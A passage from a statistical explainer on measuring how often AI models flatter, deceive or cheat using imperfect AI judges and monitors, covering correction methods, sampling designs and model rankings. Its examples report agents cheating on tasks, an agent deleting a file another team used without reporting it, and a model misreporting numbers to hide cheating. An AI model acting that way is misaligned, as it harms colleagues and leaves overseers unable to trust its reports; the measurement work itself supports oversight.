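Gao and colleagues checked the theory by resampling their data and counting how many human ratings a test needed to detect a difference with 80% power. Across metrics, the correlation between the number of ratings saved and the share the theory predicted was 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

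### High agreement without any saving

High agreement with people, which researchers often report to justify using a judge, doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any human labels. Suppose 3.1% of responses contain flattery, and a judge flags 3.1% of responses at random. Out of 10,000 responses, 310 contain flattery and the judge flags 310, but only about 10 responses are in both groups. The judge makes about 300 misses and 300 false alarms, so it agrees with people on 94% of items, as often as the judge in the running example. Its measured rate is correct on average, but ρ is 0, so using it in the correction saves no human labels.

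Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%. The judge in this case has no bias, but it saves no human labels because the researcher doesn't know that the bias is zero, and estimating it takes as many human labels as estimating the flattery rate directly.

A judge with a large bias can still greatly reduce the number of human labels needed if its verdicts correlate closely with the human ones, because the correction removes the bias. A researcher choosing a judge for this purpose should therefore compare judges by this correlation, not by agreement rate or bias.

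### When human labels alone are better

Lee and colleagues ask whether a researcher with a fixed number of human labels should use them to correct a judge or simply average them. Their answer is less favourable to judges because they use the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its sample-efficiency factor is

ρ²/(1−ρ²)

which is exactly 1 less than the factor for PPI++, because PPI++ also uses the human share, which contributes a factor of 1. In the running example, Rogan–Gladen has a factor of 2.1 and needs about 745 human labels for ±2 points.

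This factor exceeds 1 only if ρ² is above one half, the condition given earlier. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85.4%, or the judge won't help at any true rate. At 90%, the judge helps if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, it helps if the true rate is between 6% and 94%.

PPI++ could still save some human labels with the seven judges that failed this condition on Chatbot Arena, but fewer than half, because their ρ² is below one half. The two sets of findings are consistent, because if a judge is no more accurate than the model under test, PPI++ has a factor of at most 2, so Rogan–Gladen has a factor of at most 1 and can't beat human labels alone.

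Lee and colleagues give a planning example in which relabelling about 200 items, half from each true class, makes the interval shorter than 0.1. The judge has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.70, its measured rate is 0.30, and the noisy set is very large. This example is unusually favourable because the measured rate equals the judge's false-alarm rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even so, their formula gives a length of about 0.13 for 100 items per class. It gives 0.096 for 200 per class, so the figure of 200 seems to be the number per class.

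Their rule for splitting the relabelled items between the two classes, given earlier, needs the judge's error rates. They suggest estimating these from a pilot of, say, 10 items of each class, adding the same imaginary success and failure as in their interval. A pilot this small can give an unreliable split. For the judge in the running example, the rule gives 2.5 items without flattery for each item with flattery if the pilot contains one miss and no false alarms, but 5 if it contains one false alarm and no misses.

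### Splitting a budget between people and the judge

So far we have assumed that the noisy set is free or that its size is fixed. If judged items cost money, the researcher also has to decide how many to buy. In this design, which statisticians call double sampling, a cheap, fallible method labels every item and an expensive, accurate one checks a random sample of them. Tenenbein worked out the method for yes/no data in 1970, including how best to split a budget between the two kinds of label.

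Let a human label cost c and an item with the judge's label cost c′. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the share of items that people should relabel:

m/N = √((1−ρ²)c′ / (ρ²c))

The total cost, as a share of what human labels alone would cost for the same precision, is then

(√(1−ρ²) + √(ρ²c′/c))²

At $1 per human label and 1 cent per judged item, people should relabel about 7% of the items in the running example. The table gives the cheapest design for an interval of ±2 points.

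| Price of a judged item | Human labels | Judged items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 574 | 8,240 | $656 |
| 10 cents | 729 | 3,313 | $1,061 |
| Above 27 cents | 1,537 | none | $1,537 |

The exact split matters little. Using all 10,000 items and 560 human labels would cost $660, only $4 more than the best design.

A judge with a lower correlation has to be much cheaper to be worth using. For the PersistBench judge, with ρ² ≈ 0.20, a judged item must cost less than about 5.6% of a human label. If a judged item costs 1 cent and a human label costs $1, using this judge would reduce the total cost by only 12%. The label prices Hakimi and colleagues paid are close to this ratio, if the items themselves cost nothing.

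### Dividing the items into groups

The correction can save more human labels if the judge is better on some items than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the items into groups, called strata, before anyone relabels them. They apply PPI++ to each group with its own weight λ, then average the results in proportion to group size. Groups need more human labels if they are large or if the judge's labels leave a lot of uncertainty. The best number for each group is proportional to its share of all items multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the human label and λ times the judge's label.

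In the earlier case, half the responses were short and half were long, flattery was equally common in both, and the judge's specificity was 0.98 on short responses and 0.92 on long ones. For an interval of ±2 points, correcting the two groups separately with the best split of labels would take about 470 human labels instead of 500. The best split puts 58% of the labels on long responses. The saving is modest because the judge is fairly good on both groups.

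The researcher can't know the standard deviations before people have labelled the items. Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's confidence scores. If the scores are misleading, the split will be inefficient, but the interval will still be valid in large samples.

They tested the method on three real datasets, dividing the items into ten groups by the judge's score. For Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries, people had rated whether each summary was supported by its source. With the stratified method, 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings alone. They also report that, compared with human ratings alone, PPI++ narrowed the interval on this dataset by about 10% and the stratified method by as much as 20%. A 20% narrower interval would make 300 ratings equivalent to about 470, so the figure of 600, which is read from a graph, may be too high. Stratifying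 increased the reduction in width from 20% to 30% on AttributedQA, a test of whether answers are correct and supported by a document, and from 25% to 35% on images of galaxies.

When a judge gives only yes/no verdicts, dividing the items by verdict and relabelling the same share of each group gives the same precision as ordinary PPI++. Relabelling a larger share of the flagged items can improve precision. To improve it further, the researcher needs graded scores or other information about the items, such as topic or length.

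### Several judges at different prices

A more expensive judge is worth using only if its higher correlation makes up for its higher price. In the running example, the judge has ρ² = 0.67 and costs 1 cent per item, and human labels cost $1 each. By the cost formula above, a better judge with ρ² = 0.80 would be worth at most 5.3 cents per item. If the better judge cost 10 cents per item, the cheaper one would give the same precision for about 20% less.

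A researcher can also combine judges. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPPI, a method for choosing how many items each judge, or combination of judges, should label within a budget. It requires the correlations among all the judges and the human labels, which the researcher estimates from items labelled by both people and every judge. In one possible design, a cascade, people correct an expensive judge on a few items, the expensive judge corrects a cheap one on more items, and the cheap judge labels the rest.

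In the MultiPPI experiments, 250 items already had human labels, and the budget covered only the judges. For estimating how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, the judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the simpler methods, correcting with Flash alone was best at small budgets, and using both models on every item was best at large ones. Pro alone was never best, because its verdicts correlated with the human ones no better than Flash's did. MultiPPI had a lower error than all the simpler methods at every budget.

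The second experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check mathematical proofs after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Shorter reasoning was more useful at small budgets, and longer reasoning at large ones. Longer reasoning helped by increasing the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, but it didn't consistently reduce the judge's bias.

Adding judges means estimating more correlations from the same human labels. In the third experiment, which checked facts in biographies, coverage fell about one percentage point below the intended 95% at large budgets. Cowen-Breen and colleagues found that the shortfall didn't occur if the number of fully labelled items grew with the budget.

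### From a pilot to a sample size

The required number of human labels depends on θ and ρ², which the researcher doesn't know in advance. The practical solution is a pilot: people first relabel a random sample of, say, 100 items. In the running example, the expected counts are 18 correct detections, 2 misses, 4 false alarms and 76 correct rejections. The squared correlation comes directly from these counts:

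ρ² = (18 × 76 − 2 × 4)² / (20 × 80 × 22 × 78) ≈ 0.67

The denominator is the product of the numbers of items with and without flattery according to people, and then according to the judge.

For an interval of ±h around the estimate, the researcher then sets

m = θ(1−θ)(1−ρ²) / ((h/1.96)² − θ(1−θ)ρ²/N)

With θ = 0.20, ρ² = 0.67, h = 0.02 and N = 10,000, this gives about 560 human labels. The 100 pilot items count towards the total because they are a random sample, so people have about 460 left to label.

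An estimate of ρ² from 100 items is rough because it depends on a few judge errors. A pilot with 20 flattering responses, 3 misses and 6 false alarms would give ρ² ≈ 0.54 and, for a very large noisy set, a target of about 700 labels. With 1 miss and 2 false alarms, ρ² would be 0.83 and the target only about 270, little more than half the number actually needed. It is therefore safer to plan with a ρ² near the low end of the values consistent with the pilot. If that guess is too low, the only consequence is that the final interval is narrower than necessary.

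A pilot of 20 is too small even if the judge is good. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, using 20 human labels and 800 items that had only metric scores. The test based on PPI++ should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but it found one 10% to 12% of the time when the correlation was 0.7, and 7% to 9% of the time when it was 0.3. The rate was close to 5% when they used the true variances and covariance, so the main problem was estimating them from so few labels. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences and recalculates the result each time, kept the rate close to 5% even with 20 labels.

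The researcher can also choose pilot items more efficiently than at random. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tested seven ways of choosing items to measure agreement between a judge and people, and improved the precision of that measurement by up to 41% compared with random sampling. It also derived a bound on how many human annotations the measurement needs. But the researcher can reuse deliberately chosen items in the correction only with the inverse weights described earlier.

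The researcher should fix m after the pilot. Someone who keeps adding labels until the interval is narrow enough will tend to stop when the relabelled sample happens to contain unusually few judge errors, so the interval will contain the true rate less often than it should.

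## What changes when the behaviour is rare?

So far the model in the running example has flattered its user on 20% of items. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task, are much less common. Suppose the true rate is 2% and everything else stays the same, with 10,000 items and a judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95. On average, the noisy set then breaks down as follows:

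| | Judge records flattery | Judge records none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Flattery absent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Of the 670 recorded cases, 490 (73%) are false positives. When the true rate was 20%, only 18% of the same judge's recorded cases were false positives.

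### Why specificity dominates

The bias is now 4.7 points, from 4.9 points of false alarms minus 0.2 points of misses. The break-even formula gives a ceiling of 0.0196/0.047² ≈ 8.9, so even an unlimited noisy set is only as accurate as about nine clean items, down from 400. That few clean items are nearly useless here, since 83% of such sets would contain no flattery at all. Guessing 0% without running any test would be off by 2 points, less than half the error of the noisy set.

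Because 98% of the items contain no flattery, a one-point change in specificity moves the measured rate by 0.98 percentage points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.02. Perfect sensitivity would make the estimate slightly worse, because the misses currently offset a few of the false alarms. Perfect specificity would lower the measured rate to 1.8% and raise the ceiling to 4,900 clean items.

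Most of the recorded cases are real only if the false-alarm rate satisfies

1 − Sp < θ·Se/(1−θ)

With this judge's sensitivity, the specificity has to be above 98.2% if the true rate is 2%, and above 99.8% if the true rate is 0.2%. As a rough rule, the false-alarm rate must be lower than the behaviour rate.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This point was central to a dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020, a team led by Stanford researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and allowing for test errors, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases.

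The team estimated specificity from 401 blood samples known to be free of the antibodies, two of which had tested positive. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the 50 positives. But with only two false alarms, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, pointed out that a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce all 50 positives even if no participant had been infected. They also objected that the team had recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people who suspected they had been ill.

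The team later pooled 13 sets of known negative samples, with 16 false alarms among 3,324. If all the sets share one false-alarm rate, it is probably below 0.8%, which would mean that at most about 27 of the survey's 50 positives were false and some of the infections were real. But the results varied between sets. One had no false alarms in 1,102 samples and another had 4 in 150. Applying the pooled rate to the survey therefore assumes that its participants resembled the pooled samples. A researcher who validates a judge on one collection of responses and uses it on another makes the same assumption.

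### What random relabelling gains

Random relabelling still removes the bias at a true rate of 2%, but the judge's labels now add little precision. Among 300 relabelled items, only about 6 contain flattery, and the judge raises about 15 false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones falls from 0.67 to

ρ² = 0.7225 × 0.0196/0.0625 ≈ 0.23

so the sample-efficiency factor of PPI++ is 1/(1−0.23), or about 1.3. The table assumes a very large noisy set. An interval of ±2 points would be useless for a rate of 2%, so the last column uses ±0.5 points.

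| Method | Variance relative to human labels alone | Standard error, m = 300 | Human labels for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 0.81 points | 3,010 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.4 | 1.49 points | 10,280 |
| PPI | 2.5 | 1.28 points | 7,500 |
| PPI++ | 0.77 | 0.71 points | 2,330 |

When only 2% of items contain flattery, Rogan–Gladen and PPI both give worse estimates than ignoring the judge. PPI does worse because the judge is wrong on 5.1% of items, which is more than the share that contain flattery. PPI++ avoids this by reducing the weight it gives the judge's labels to 0.27.

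The judge errs more often than the behaviour occurs, so the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved also applies, and using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The limit makes no difference here, because this judge reduces that number by less than a quarter.

### Relabelling by verdict

A random sample spends human labels badly when the behaviour is rare. Only 6.7% of the labels go to flagged items, which contain 90% of the flattery and are also the ones whose true label is most uncertain. The remedy is to draw separate random samples from the flagged and the unflagged items, at different rates, and then weight the results by the size of each group:

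θ̂ = (share flagged × share of relabelled flagged items with flattery) + (share unflagged × share of relabelled unflagged items with flattery)

The weights keep this estimate unbiased however the researcher divides the labels. To find the best division, let f be the fraction of the m human labels that goes to flagged items, and let a be the true share of flagged items that show the behaviour. The flagged group then contributes p²·a(1−a)/(f·m) to the variance. Since p·a is the share of all items that the judge detects correctly, θ·Se, and p(1−a) is the share of false alarms, (1−θ)(1−Sp), the numerator equals θ(1−θ)·Se(1−Sp). The same step for the unflagged group gives θ(1−θ)·Sp(1−Se). For a very large noisy set, the total is

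m × variance = θ(1−θ) × [Se(1−Sp)/f + Sp(1−Se)/(1−f)]

The variance is smallest when the labels are divided in proportion to the square roots of the two numerators:

f = √(Se(1−Sp)) / (√(Se(1−Sp)) + √(Sp(1−Se)))

Inserting this f turns the square bracket into (√(Se(1−Sp)) + √(Sp(1−Se)))². Human labels alone have m × variance = θ(1−θ), so the sample-efficiency factor is

1/(√(Se(1−Sp)) + √(Sp(1−Se)))²

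For this judge, the two square roots are √0.045 ≈ 0.212 and √0.095 ≈ 0.308. About 41% of the labels should go to flagged items, and the factor is 1/0.520² ≈ 3.7. This reduces the human labels needed for an interval of ±0.5 points from 3,010 to about 820. A judge with J = 0 has a factor of exactly 1, so it saves no labels.

Neither result depends on the true rate θ, so the factor is 3.7 whether flattery appears in 20% of items or 0.2%. At 20%, this is only a small gain over random relabelling, which already achieved 3.1. At 2%, it is nearly three times the factor from random relabelling. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that the human-labelled items are a simple random sample.

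A researcher can get most of the benefit without knowing Se and Sp by splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged items, which gives a factor of 3.6. Putting 90% of the labels on flagged items lowers the factor to 1.0, so the judge provides no benefit.

Relabelling by verdict also changes which judge is best. False alarms caused most of the uncorrected bias, but people can now find and discard them with little effort, while misses remain scattered among thousands of unflagged items. Suppose a new prompt makes the judge flag more items, raising its sensitivity to 0.99 and lowering its specificity to 0.85. The measured rate would be 16.7%, much further from the true rate than before, yet the factor would rise from 3.7 to 4.4.

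### Missed cases and the rule of three

The weak point of this design is the unflagged sample. With 300 human labels, the best split puts about 122 on flagged items and 178 on unflagged ones. Labellers would find about 33 real cases among the flagged items. Only 0.2% of unflagged items contain missed flattery, so labellers would find an average of 0.4 cases in that sample, and in 68% of repetitions they would find none.

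The estimate is then about 1.8%, which is slightly low. The larger problem is that the confidence interval is too narrow, because the usual formula treats a group with no observed cases as having no uncertainty. It gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points when the real figure is 0.42. When people do find one missed case, it represents about 52 others and raises the estimate by half a percentage point.

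Finding no cases still puts a limit on how common they can be. If the behaviour occurs at rate θ, the chance of seeing none of it in n independent items is (1−θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

θ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n correctly labelled items shows the behaviour, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For example, if a researcher finds no flattery in 300 correctly labelled items, the rate of flattery is below 1% with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researcher needs 3,000 correctly labelled items with no cases.

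For the 178 unflagged items, the limit is 3/178, or 1.7%. Since 93.3% of all items are unflagged, missed cases could add up to 1.6 points to the estimate of 1.8%. The sample alone therefore can't rule out that the judge misses nearly half of the flattery. To limit this possible addition to 0.5 points, people would have to check about 560 unflagged items and find no flattery.

Some evaluators check only the flagged cases, which gives a lower bound. At NIST, the US standards institute, people validated every instance of successful cheating that it reported from its transcripts of AI agents, but NIST notes that its review tool may have missed others. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute instead revised an automated monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated its misses on cheating examples that people had found by hand. It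 describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. Unless people confirm the flagged cases, a rate is a lower bound only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the misses. At a true rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the monitor would need a specificity above 99.8%.

Checking every flagged item can also give a much tighter upper limit from the rule of three. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 items and people reject all 500. With no confirmed cases in 10,000 items, θ·Se is below 3/10,000, so if the sensitivity is 0.90, θ is below 0.033%. Using the same 500 human labels on a clean set would give a limit of 0.6%. But the sensitivity has to be estimated from other data, because this set contains no known cases. If it is really 0.50, the limit is 0.06%. Known cases may also be easier to detect than undiscovered ones, so a sensitivity estimated from them may be too high.

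### A published deception rate

Publishing a monitor's error rates alongside a behaviour rate helps readers correct that rate, but precision is awkward to use for this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that read the written reasoning of two models in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

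Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of responses that are correctly flagged, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed ones:

θ = p × precision/recall

This gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, almost the same as the measured rates. But the calculation assumes that precision is also 81% in ordinary use, and precision falls as the behaviour becomes rarer, as it did in the running example.

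If the specificity carries over instead, the answer depends on what share s of the validation conversations were deceptive, which OpenAI does not give. The false-alarm rate on the validation data follows from the published figures:

1 − Sp = recall × (1/precision − 1) × s/(1−s) ≈ 0.197 × s/(1−s)

Inserting this specificity in the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the recall as the sensitivity, gives:

| Deceptive share of validation data | Implied specificity | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
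|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 99.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 98.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 80.3% | impossible | impossible |

If the validation set was balanced, the monitor would have flagged nearly 20% of ordinary responses even if none were deceptive. It flagged 2.1%, so either deceptive conversations made up less than about a tenth of the validation data or the monitor raises fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in validation. The second explanation is plausible, since people who build validation sets often include difficult innocent cases. In that case, the corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking could be anywhere from near zero to 2.5%, the value if there were no false alarms. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen flagged responses would narrow this range considerably, because it would measure the monitor's precision in ordinary use.

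Reading flagged cases can also show why a grader is wrong. When OpenAI investigated a low score on hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5, it traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. One type of request that the grader mislabels can produce most of the false alarms.

Some published rates are even lower. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of outputs will not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. If that is the true rate, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 99.95% would still raise more false alarms than it found violations. Keeping false alarms below a tenth of the true rate would require a false-alarm rate under about 0.005%. By the rule of three, confirming a false-alarm rate that low would require people to check about 64,000 harmless outputs and find no false alarms.

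### Cheating rates from 0.8% upwards

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

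The table shows what hypothetical graders with a sensitivity of 0.90 would record if the lowest and highest of these rates were the true ones:

| Specificity | Measured, true rate 0.8% | False share of recorded cases | Measured, true rate 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.7% | 87% | 58.4% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 58% | 56.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 12% | 56.6% |

When the behaviour occurs in only 0.8% of runs, a grader that wrongly flags one honest run in a hundred more than doubles the estimated rate. The same error rate hardly matters when the behaviour occurs in 62.8% of runs.

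None of this implies that Gray Swan's grading is inaccurate. The measured rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence of high specificity on that model's runs, because a grader with 95% specificity would record cheating in about 5% of runs even if the agent never cheated. Sampling error aside, the false-alarm rate on those runs can't be above 0.8%. But the low measured rate doesn't rule out missed cases. If the grading caught only half of the cheating, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

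Sampling error is at least as important at this level. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Finding no cheating in 140 runs would exclude only rates above about 2.1%. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that the 25 rates add up to 20%, which could be one run in five in a single scenario and none in the others. One wrong verdict in that scenario would then change the published figure to 0% or 1.6%.

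With so few recorded cases, people can read them all, but they need to read carefully. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of environments where it cheated almost 0% of the time in all but two. After skimming the flagged runs, peralice suspected the graders were faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that the cheating was real. A reviewer who expects most flags to be false can wrongly dismiss the true ones, which would make a rare behaviour look even rarer.

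Test designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a loophole in the environment and having a program check whether the agent used it. For that loophole, false alarms and misses are both close to zero, but the program can't detect any other way of cheating.

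## When does label error change which model looks better?

Researchers often measure a behaviour to compare models, for example to choose the one that flatters its users less. The measured rates can both be wrong and still put the models in the right order. Whether they do depends mainly on whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, equally often, on both models.

### When the order survives

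Suppose model A flatters on 25% of items and model B on 20%. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, their measured rates lie on the same straight line:

p_A = (1−Sp) + J·θ_A

p_B = (1−Sp) + J·θ_B

Subtracting one from the other removes the false-alarm term:

p_A − p_B = J·(θ_A − θ_B)

If J is positive, the measured gap between any two models has the same sign as the true gap, so the expected ranking is right however many models there are. Every gap also shrinks to J times its true size. With the judge in the running example, A's measured rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 26.25% and B's is 22%, so the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.25.

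If J is negative, then by the same equation label error reverses the order of every pair of models. An inverted answer key, like those described earlier for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, has J = −1 and would give the most power-seeking model the lowest score.

### What the smaller gap costs

The proof is about expected rates, and chance can still put two models in the wrong order. If the models answer different items, the number of items per model that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided 5% test is

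N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

The requirement is about 1,090 with perfect labels and about 1,590 with the judge. Most of the increase comes from dividing by the square of the gap, which multiplies the requirement by 1/J², or 1.38.

Comparing the models on the same items is more efficient. Some requests invite flattery from almost any model, and this variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's label from the other's on each item. Suppose the correlation between the two models' true labels is 0.5, and the judge's mistakes on the two responses are independent. The requirements are then:

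| | Perfect labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 1,090 | 1,590 |
| Same items for both models | 550 | 1,040 |

Testing both models on the same items halves the required test-set size when labels are perfect, but cuts it by only a third with the judge, because independent mistakes don't cancel. Fiedler recommends calculating the variance directly from the differences between the two verdicts on each item, which avoids having to assume a correlation.

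In a multiple-choice test, giving both models the same items also reduces the number of keys people need to check. If both models choose the same option, a wrong key changes both scores equally. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) points out that items on which all classifiers give the same answer can't change their order by accuracy. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the labels of the other items were always enough to identify the most accurate classifier. In the example above, the two models would differ on about 18% of the 10,000 items, so people could check only those keys, about 1,770, and still find the right order for the whole set. This doesn't work for free text, where both models may flatter but the judge may detect it in only one.

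### A judge that errs more on one model

Now suppose the judge's specificity is 0.88 on model B only, perhaps because the judge mistakes B's friendly style for flattery. B's measured rate is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 27.6%, while A's is still 26.25%, so B looks worse even though it flatters less.

The order reverses whenever B's bias exceeds A's by more than the true gap. Here A's bias is 1.25 points and B's is 7.6, a difference of 6.35 points against a true gap of 5. More items only make the wrong order look more certain:

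| Items per model | Chance that B looks worse | Chance that B looks significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 58% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Specificity has to fall fairly far, from 0.95 to below 0.897, to reverse a gap of five percentage points. But if the true rates were 21% and 20%, a fall of about 0.01 would be enough.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look better when both behave the same. Suppose two models each flatter the user on 20% of items and the judge is 94% accurate on both. If its sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 on one model but 0.70 and 1 on the other, the measured rates are 22% and 14%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to provoke harmful responses, gives a similar example in which the measured rates for two equally vulnerable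 systems are 46% and 60%. It also cites evidence that commonly used judges wrongly count some hallucinated responses as successful attacks.

Judges may also favour their own responses. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, and found that three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen ranked last by consensus but tied for first when it judged itself. On another test, MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, possibly because MindEval's more specific scoring criteria left less room for preferences about style.

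### What agreement with people guarantees

A judge with a high agreement rate can still favour one model over another. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of items, its estimate of a model's rate can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, because its mistakes may all be false alarms or all be misses. One model's rate could be too low by 1 − r and another's too high by the same amount, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only when the models' true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r).

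With a judge that agrees with people on 94% of each model's items, the order of two models is guaranteed only if they are more than 12 points apart. A model that flatters on 30% of items could measure 24%, while one that flatters on 20% could measure 26%. To guarantee the order of models five points apart, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 97.5% of each model's items. This is the worst case, and a judge with equal error rates on all models would preserve the expected order at much lower agreement. Dorner and colleagues also give a less demanding condition. With enough data, the ranking will be right if the bias on every model is less than half the smallest true gap.

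They also show that a judge weaker than the models it assesses can reverse their order. Suppose a test has two options per question and the judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge is right on 80% of questions, one model on 85% and another on 95%, and both models are right wherever the judge is.

On the 80% of questions that the judge gets right, both models match the key. On the other 20% the key is wrong, so a model scores only by making the same mistake as the judge. The weaker model is wrong on 15% of all questions, so its measured score is 80% + 15% = 95%. The stronger model is wrong on 5% and scores 85%. Any improvement in a model's accuracy lowers its measured score by the same amount. The condition for preserving the order fails because the judge accepts every wrong answer, so its specificity is zero and its J is negative on both models.

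To illustrate this on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, to grade Claude Sonnet and imaginary versions of it with some of its mistakes corrected. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3 70B to grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024. This changed the models' order considerably but did not fully reverse it. Real models are not always right where a weaker judge is, although earlier research on classifiers found that this is mostly true. The result is also less worrying for flattery, because even a weak judge may recognise it, but the judge may miss the kinds that better models still produce.

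### Sharing one correction between models

Correcting each model's rate separately handles label errors that differ between models, but it needs a relabelled sample for every model. With ten models and 300 labels each, that is 3,000 human labels. Unlike PPI++, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be applied to all ten models using the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated from one sample, provided the judge's error rates are the same on every model.

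A shared correction can't repair a wrong order, however. Both corrected rates use the same Sp and J, so subtracting them gives

(p̂_A − p̂_B)/J

When J is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw gap and is larger. In the running example, correcting both models with model A's error rates would widen the false gap from 1.35 points to about 1.6.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro with two models of similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The behaviour here is answering correctly, and the official answer key supplied the true labels. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served as the relabelled sample. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a newcomer. PPI++ used separate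 samples for the two models, with the same total number of labels. The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
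| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored Qwen clearly higher. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction, which applied Qwen's error rates to both models, divided the raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.38. This gave −33.0 points, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Applying Rogan–Gladen to each model with its own error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points even with twice as many labels.

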